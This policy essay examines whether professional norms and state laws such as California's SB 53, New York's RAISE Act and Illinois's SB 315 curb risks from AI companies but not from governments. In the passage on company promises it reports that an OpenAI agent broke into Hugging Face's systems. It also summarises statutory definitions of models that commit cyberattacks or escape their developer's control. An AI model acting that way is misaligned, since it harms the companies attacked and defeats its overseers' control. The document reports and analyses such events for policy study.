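# State and National Regulation of AI Firms, and the Government Risks It Leaves Open

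## The claim and the terms it uses

AI governance is the body of laws, professional customs and international agreements that shape how people build, share and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns companies, because they build most of the strongest systems. For instance, California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). But governments, which write the rules, also build and use AI.

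Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, asked who should govern AI and at what stage of its development. They concluded that professional norms and national standards can reduce the risks that companies create, but do much less about the risks that governments create. Whether they are right depends on what AI companies do, which kinds of harm are at issue, and what counts as a norm or a standard.

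### Frontier developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition that included danger: a highly capable model that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition uses "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will have such abilities. The paper suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a first rough test, and laws now often use that test.

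The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes how a developer makes such a system. Staff first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the data through a model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, until it has learned a broad range of patterns. In post-training, they refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers. Engineers then combine the result with other software, such as a chat interface and filters for harmful content, release it, and continue to monitor and update it. The model itself is a large file of numbers that a thief can copy, so most discussions of developers' duties to the public cover security as well as safety.

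Few organisations can afford to develop a leading system from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, note that the final training run follows a long and expensive series of experiments, many of them on models that nobody releases. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. There are also economies of scale. A model that costs millions to train may cost a few cents per use, so the company with the most customers can most easily afford to train the next one.

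Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta as probably the five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025, although together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which industry produced 87 and universities, working alone, produced one. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11. Epoch AI's staff pick the models in this count by hand, and they would presumably never learn of a classified military model. So the figures show that companies dominate publicly known AI, but they are weaker evidence about what governments have.

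### Three kinds of risk, and two sources

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguished three ways AI can lead to harm. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, for example by faking a video to disrupt politics. Structural risk, which is less familiar, arises when AI changes the situation in which people make decisions, so that even careful and well-meaning people come under pressure to do dangerous things. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to strike back. If AI helped a rival find hidden missiles and submarines, a government that had lost this confidence might escalate first in a crisis, even without any malfunction or misuse of AI. Zwetsloot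 and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is.

Other lists of AI risks look similar but treat war between countries differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but its systemic risks are effects on jobs and on people's autonomy, not war.

All three kinds describe how harm comes about, but when judging a law, it matters at least as much whose conduct would have to change. *Firm risk* is harm from what AI companies build, release or fail to secure. *Government risk* is harm from governments' own AI work, their use of AI against people or rivals, or competition between governments. Each can take the form of an accident, misuse or structural pressure. Accidents include the failure of a company's product or an army's autonomous weapon, and misuse includes a fraudster's use of a chatbot or a police ministry's abuse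 of automated surveillance.

Two of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples show why the source matters. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking system because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their vehicle look bad beside competitors'. What looked like an accident had a structural cause, which a legislature, regulator or court can address by penalizing such shortcuts. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, described a similar pressure on governments when he said that the United States would probably pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it found itself at a disadvantage. But no legislature has authority over both the United States and its adversaries, so nobody can change the incentives for both at once.

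Some cases involve both kinds of risk. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model, the poor security is firm risk and whatever the service then does with the model is government risk. Also, not every AI company is a frontier developer. Emery-Xu and colleagues open with Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours had some 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. This is clearly firm risk, but a law on companies that train frontier models would not cover it.

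### Who enforces, and when

Emery-Xu and colleagues classify ways of governing AI by who does most of the enforcing and when the rules mainly apply. The main enforcers can be subnational groups, national governments or an international body. The rules can apply mainly while people develop a technology, while it spreads to new actors (proliferation), or once people use it (deployment).

The answer to "who" depends on what prevents good behaviour. A norm is enough when developers are willing to follow a common practice and only need to know which one. When each of them gains by cutting corners whatever the others do, somebody has to hand out rewards and penalties. The answer to "when" depends partly on how dangerous people think AI is. Those who think it very dangerous want several lines of defence, so they favour starting early, while those who think it mostly beneficial would rather leave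 development alone and regulate use. Starting early also has the practical advantage that fewer organisations need watching, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it.

Crossing the two questions gives nine options, here in simplified form:

| Stage | Subnational groups enforce | National governments enforce | An international body enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | *Asilomar*: a profession sets limits on research and shuns members who break them | *National verification*: governments cap a technology, enforce the cap at home and penalise countries that do not | *International verification*: an agency monitors development and ensures compliance |
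| Proliferation | *Publication norms*: researchers agree on what to keep to themselves | *Non-proliferation*: governments in a "club" keep the technology from spreading outside it | *International monopoly*: a single body controls the technology |
| Deployment | *Soft law*: experts spread good practice | *National standards*: governments set binding rules on use, such as licences | *International regulation*: an organisation sets rules on use |

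The name Asilomar comes from the 1975 California meeting where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. Besides domestic law, the middle column includes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it is upheld mainly by governments.

The authors do not always follow their own definitions. They say that a standard counts as national only if the law enforces it, and that a non-binding standard is generally soft law even when a government agency issues it. Yet their table lists the standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) under national standards, even though NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Under the stated definitions, the framework is soft law. Those definitions are a more useful guide than the table because the argument depends on whether anyone can compel a company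 to comply.

### Two meanings of "subnational"

In the table, "subnational" means professions, companies and non-profit organisations, whereas in American policy debate it usually means states. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote that a shift in policymaking "at the subnational level" had put US states at the forefront of American AI law. An earlier Carnegie Endowment (2023) publication used "subnational jurisdictions" for cities, states, provinces and regions. This usage matters more now that, as Stanford HAI describes, federal policy has moved towards deregulation while state legislatures have passed a record number of AI bills.

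The two meanings have little in common. A profession can refuse to publish a colleague's paper or to work with them, while a state can fine a company or take it to court. State law therefore has no cell of its own among the nine. It works like a national standard applied to a smaller territory. Emery-Xu and colleagues object that subnational governance relies on the disapproval of peers, but this objection does not apply to a state statute. Their doubts about national standards do apply, probably with more force, since a state has even less power over a defence ministry or a foreign rival than a national government has. Any test of what domestic rules can do should include both private norms and state laws, under separate names.

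### The claim, as its authors put it

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that national standards "mitigate risks from firms" but are "hard to enforce against secretive defense establishments", and that governments sometimes write national security exemptions into the standards. They are more cautious about competition between countries. If AI could dramatically shift the balance of power, they write, national standards and Asilomar-style norms "may not effectively address risks that derive from intergovernmental competition", though they would help "at the margin" against risks from firms.

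The part of the claim about firms is more modest than it first appears, at least for norms. The authors think professional and company norms work best when a field agrees on what governance is for and when neither profit nor security outweighs the disapproval of colleagues. They expect norms to be too weak where a technology would "fabulously enrich" the first company to develop it. Frontier AI seems to be such a technology, given how much its developers are willing to spend on it. If so, norms alone should be too weak for frontier developers, as they are for governments, and the hopeful half of the claim must rest mostly on binding law.

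The paper supports these claims with reasoning about incentives and with historical cases such as Asilomar and a century and a half of arms control treaties. It does not measure how much risk any rule has removed. It was published in 2024, before California's governor signed SB 53, so the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 are a fair test of its argument.

For that purpose the claim divides into six premises:

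1. A few companies build frontier AI, and law can bind them. Governments are notorious for breaking treaties, the authors observe, whereas even countries that lag in technology can impose billion-dollar fines on Google. This premise weakens if governments take over development themselves, which the authors think they may try to do once they see how far behind they are.
2. Norms restrain companies and researchers only under the two conditions above, agreement on ends and a modest prize for breaking ranks.
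3. Binding requirements do reduce firm risk. That takes more than a statute. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the biggest obstacle in practice was regulators' lack of money and skill, and several leading developers no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of their training datasets.
4. Governments' own military and intelligence work escapes these requirements, through secrecy or through exemption.
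5. A country that binds its own companies cannot bind its rivals, and fear of falling behind tempts each country to lower its safeguards. The authors therefore suspect that national standards may need a non-proliferation regime around them to be effective.
6. Rules on companies do not restrain governments by some indirect route. The authors never say this outright, but the contrast they draw depends on it. It also sits awkwardly with the premise that companies build frontier AI, because a defence ministry that has to buy its models from a regulated company may get the safeguards along with them.

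## Rules made by professions and companies

Professions and companies usually make rules for a new technology before legislatures do. This private form of subnational governance works without courts. Experts in the field agree on a norm and teach it to newcomers. Colleagues shun anyone who breaks it, and employers or customers may also punish the offender. Employees can put similar pressure on their own company by protesting or resigning.

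Publication norms, under which researchers keep dangerous findings to themselves, are a simple example. In 1940 the physicist Leó Szilard persuaded a colleague, Louis Turner, not to publish the idea of a plutonium bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues think publication might have radically altered world history. The idea could have appealed to Germany because a plutonium bomb does not require separating uranium isotopes, which is very difficult. But Szilard's request only limited what scientists published. The US government later built a plutonium bomb in secret and dropped it on Nagasaki in 1945.

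AI researchers used to publish nearly everything, including their code, but have become more guarded after seeing others misuse it. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, began asking authors to describe the likely impact of their work, and IBM gave up facial recognition. Emery-Xu and colleagues see such steps as a sign that the profession can shape how its discoveries spread. But these steps required little sacrifice, since an impact statement takes an afternoon to write and facial recognition was never central to IBM's business.

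### The Asilomar conference

The best-known private rules in modern science concern recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put it into bacteria, and some of them worried about creating a germ that could cause cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments until they understood the dangers better. Researchers seem to have respected this moratorium, although no law required it.

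In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The safest work needed only ordinary good practice. Riskier work required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the participants agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. The general moratorium then ended, as had been planned from the start. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the scientists were the most determined to lift it, and that the field would not have accepted tighter limits.

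The organisers chose the participants carefully and kept the discussion technical. This protected the science from uninformed politics, but it also left the wider public with little say over a risk it would share. Some people living near the laboratories objected, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted some of the research for several months. In 1977 the council passed its own binding rules.

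In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. A biologist who ignored them risked their funding as well as their reputation. Asilomar is therefore weaker evidence that purely private rules work than its fame suggests. AI has no equivalent funder, since frontier developers get their money from investors and customers.

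Emery-Xu and colleagues list gene-edited babies among the misuses that Asilomar failed to prevent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, but it was a Chinese court that sent him to prison. Blaming Asilomar for this is a little unfair, because the organisers had left human genetic engineering off the agenda.

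They had also left off biological weapons, the more serious gap for judging government risk. The Soviet Union was then building Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later described how its scientists used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the Asilomar model offers no way to restrain experts who work outside the profession's social circles or whose rewards are not professional, and both descriptions fit a scientist in a secret military laboratory.

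AI researchers followed the biologists' example in 2017, meeting at Asilomar and drawing up a list of principles for their own field. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The biologists had been able to name the experiments they wanted to postpone. Emery-Xu and colleagues judge that the AI meeting fell short of the biologists' because it adopted no concrete measures to contain risk.

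### Google's weapons pledge

Emery-Xu and colleagues present Google as a case in which employees' disapproval was strong enough to enforce a norm. The case is a good test of their two conditions for norms: agreement on ends, and no stronger incentive from profit or security.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and could have improved the targeting of strikes. Google let the contract lapse. In June 2018 it published AI principles that included a promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons, although it said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The staff had an unusually strong bargaining position, because the contract was small by Google's standards and rivals would gladly have hired many of the protesters. Even so, they changed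 only what Google did, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge and a similar one about surveillance. In a blog post explaining the new principles, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law, but they no longer prohibit any specific use.

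In 2018 much of Google's workforce agreed that the company should stay out of war, and its leaders at least went along. By 2025 the leaders were describing national security work as something a responsible company should do. Employees had also lost some of their power to object. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of them after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

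Google gave the kind of reason that Emery-Xu and colleagues had expected to defeat a norm. They warned that nationalism tends to override other ideals, citing European workers who marched for international solidarity on May Day 1914 and for the Emperor three months later. Google's reversal therefore removes one of the paper's success stories but supports its theory.

Google's rule is also relevant to the larger claim about governments because it limited what armies could obtain from a company, while most private rules on AI concern a company's products. It lasted less than seven years, and Google could end it without asking anyone. Other companies still set similar limits, and Anthropic's led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

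### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written plan for dealing with dangerous abilities in its models, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. The company lists these abilities and describes how it will test for them and which safeguards it will have in place before it further develops or releases a model that has them. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

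At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The signatories included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, so the pledge covered more of the industry than any one country's law could. Some laws now require frameworks, but the companies still choose most of the content.

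They have kept some of these promises to their own disadvantage. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the tighter security and stronger filters that its policy required for models able to help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It did so as a precaution, because it was not sure whether the model had reached that level. OpenAI took similar precautions over biological risks for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in late September 2026 because of safety concerns.

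Other promises have become weaker:

- **Google, March 2025.** The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model. It explained that the first release was experimental.
- **OpenAI, April 2025.** In a new version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make sure that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.
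- **Anthropic, February 2026.** Anthropic had originally committed itself to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It dropped the promise to do so whatever its rivals did, and promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals in its place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that some of the strictest safeguards were beyond what any developer could achieve alone.

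Whether companies kept or weakened a promise seems to depend on how much keeping it would hurt them in competition with rivals. Extra security and filters are expensive, but the model still reaches customers. Postponing one release is a greater disadvantage, and OpenAI did it at a time of intense public scrutiny. An open-ended pause while rivals continue could make a company lose its place at the frontier, and this is the promise that Anthropic withdrew and OpenAI made conditional. Google's late report does not fit this pattern as well, because publishing on time would have put the company at little disadvantage. Haste may be enough to explain the delay.

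The two stated reasons also suggest that these companies would accept more restraint if their rivals did too. If so, the lack of anyone who can hold them all to the same rule is a bigger obstacle than disagreement about goals.

Disapproval inside a company can also fail. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The New York Times* later reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months earlier (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The newspaper based its account on company emails in which executives called for faster testing. If the account is right, people with the relevant expertise saw a problem and objected, as the theory of norms requires, but nobody with the power to change the schedule listened in time.

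### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic led to a new set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft, and Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*.

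Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the model from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls are working and sees that the company fixes any problems.
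3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. It also had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on some. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The target for board committees is softer. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI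 task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies must hire auditors by a set date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Outside audits are the most useful part, because a company that grades its own tests has a reason to be lenient. But the company chooses the auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board. The auditor also need only check whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are strong enough, and the companies are writing the minimum standards themselves. Rugaber and colleagues observe that the companies were already taking some of the measures in some form or had promised to.

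The signatories disagree about whether safety requires slower development. Amodei had been calling for a slowdown and said after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown, according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. People with such different views can all agree to audits and committees, which may be why the four layers describe procedures but do not name any level of danger at which a company must stop.

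The accord also gives companies little reason to join or comply when doing so would reduce their profits. A company can stay out, as Microsoft and Amazon did, or sign and miss a deadline, and nobody has said what the consequences would be. Companies tend to follow private rules more closely when they expect a law to follow if they don't. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, but on the day of the signing Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

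Consumer protection law could provide a kind of penalty, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about their own practices. But Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

Public opinion is probably the strongest pressure on the signatories. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Public worry on that scale can bring executives to the White House, but it is less suited to checking whether Google's auditor asked the right questions in January.

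The accord does even less about government risk. Trump signed it, but all four of its steps are for companies to take. On the same day, he launched America.gov, a chatbot that helps people use government services, and said that bad actors could not "in theory" hack it. The Straits Times reports that he gave no evidence.

### The case for private regulators

Despite this record, private rules have advantages. Experts in a field often understand a risk before officials do, and they can change a guideline in weeks, while a statute may take years. They can also act where governments have done nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a private body that proposes to screen orders for synthetic DNA to keep people from buying what they need to make a dangerous germ. According to that body, 94% of countries have no national oversight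 of research that could have both peaceful and harmful uses. In those countries, screening by the seller may be the only check on a buyer.

Some observers welcomed the Joint Commitment for similar reasons. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the commitment balanced regulation with room for innovation, including work on making models safer.

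*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system intended to keep these advantages and give developers a reason to comply. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused their models. The certifying bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, so that the public could learn which approach worked best.

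Ball would certify companies rather than individual models. He argues that developers now update their models almost weekly, and that in a few years much smaller developers' models will meet a legal threshold that only frontier models meet today. A company-wide certificate could cover a developer's research practices, its security, and everything it builds, including models it uses only internally.

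Ball points out that a certifier, as a third party, could also pass safety information between competitors. Companies that share it directly risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many kinds of agreement between rivals. The same law may discourage companies from agreeing to slow down together, which makes the conditional promises in their safety frameworks harder to act on.

A developer that can choose its regulator may choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid private agencies to rate their mortgage securities, could switch to another agency, and got top ratings for many securities that later collapsed. Ball includes safeguards to keep certifiers from competing by being lenient, but they depend on officials who can tell a good certifier from a bad one. That takes some of the technical skill that he thinks a government regulator would struggle to acquire.

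Critics of self-policing also want to strengthen liability, not trade it away. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans. Ball's liability shield is narrower than this objection implies, because it covers only misuse by customers. His proposed certificate would probably not protect OpenAI from the class-action lawsuit it faces over the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's own agent did the hacking.

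The incentive in Ball's scheme is protection from lawsuits, which comes from the state. Professions can offer their members esteem, but neither they nor groups of companies can change what a developer owes to the people it harms. Only a legislature or a court can do that, so even this largely private system has to begin with a statute.

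## State laws on frontier developers

Three US states have laws specifically about frontier developers. California's governor signed one in September 2025, New York's in December 2025 and Illinois's in July 2026. All three laws make safety frameworks, which companies first adopted voluntarily, a legal requirement. Only California's law, SB 53, is in force, so nearly all the evidence about how such laws work comes from there.

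### How a state can reach a global company

A state court can hear any lawsuit against a company headquartered in the state. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are within about an hour's drive, so California's courts have this power over most of the leading American developers.

Other states have to rely on what a company does within their borders. In 1945 the US Supreme Court let Washington State collect unemployment contributions from a Missouri shoe company because the company's salesmen worked in Washington. In 2021 it let courts in Montana and Minnesota hear lawsuits against Ford over crashes in those states. Ford had first sold the cars elsewhere, but it did so much business in both states that it could expect to be sued there. The same reasoning probably applies to an AI company with many paying customers in a state.

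States can also set conditions on what companies sell to their residents. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the farms affected were in other states. New York's AI law similarly covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). A developer without an office in New York may therefore still have to comply if people use its model there.

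Consumer and tort law can apply to a company even where there is no AI statute. Every state forbids deceptive business practices and lets its attorney general sue over them. Tort law lets people sue for harm caused by a company's carelessness or defective product. Florida has no frontier law, but on 1 June 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

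A state has the least power over a foreign developer that gives its model away. If a Chinese company puts a model online for anyone to download and has no office, customers or property in California, a California court could do little to collect a fine from it.

### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. That bill would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers. It would also have required a "kill switch", meaning the ability to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the kill switch as one of the bill's most controversial provisions. SB 53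 has no such requirement and relies mainly on disclosure. Lobbying by the technology industry also weakened SB 53, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a *large* frontier developer and has more duties.

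The revenue threshold spares small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would have only the lighter duties, however capable its model. It would have to report serious incidents, as every frontier developer must, but it would face no fine under the act because the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

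The computing threshold has a similar weakness. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it, though more soon would. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. More efficient training could also produce models with dangerous abilities that stay below the threshold. From January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

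### What SB 53 requires

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

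A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must cover tests and safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, protection against theft, and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The act lets the company decide how to address each topic.

The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore still abandon a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but it must do so openly.

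A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. A developer may remove passages to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt.

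Developers give other information only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

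Employees who work on the risk of such incidents can report concerns about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The company may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to keep them quiet. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

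These rules give employees like those whose warnings OpenAI reportedly ignored somewhere else to report their concerns. But the rules cover only people whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A large developer that breaks the reporting rules, makes a misleading statement or fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spends $1 million on computing and infrastructure in less than 15 minutes. The penalty alone is unlikely to deter a company of that size, though a public lawsuit might.

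### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The act now closely follows California's law, with a few important differences, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). For example, New York gives its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

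Illinois started from the same template. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became the first state law to require an independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as going significantly further than the other two states.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Their main provisions are below, with New York's and Illinois's additions to California's law in bold.

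| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Thresholds | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework and transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | **72 hours** | **72 hours** |
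| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency **and attorney general** |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | **Every year** |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes, with **stronger duties on internal reporting** |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation; some summaries give $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, **$3 million for later ones** |
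| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and **Department of Financial Services** | Attorney general |
| Fees from large developers | None | **Yes** | **Yes** |

Illinois kept its audit requirement, but CSIS found that legislators removed compulsory outside checks from drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California's final text only requires companies to disclose how they used outside evaluators. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported that Illinois legislators responded to concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying who may act as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect company secrets.

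The auditor checks whether a developer meets its own safety commitments, according to Particle News, which also reports the 72-hour deadline in the Illinois bill. Like the audit in September's Joint Commitment, this one does not test whether the commitments are strict enough, but the Illinois attorney general can fine a company that skips the audit.

The fees may prove as useful as the audit, because regulators' lack of money and skill has long made AI laws hard to enforce. New York charges large developers to fund its oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and Illinois's fees are meant to do the same.

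Because the three laws are similar, a company can prepare most of its paperwork once. All three let developers satisfy some duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). KPMG (2026) suggests that the state requirements could become a national standard in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source developers.

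### When an AI agent breaks into another company

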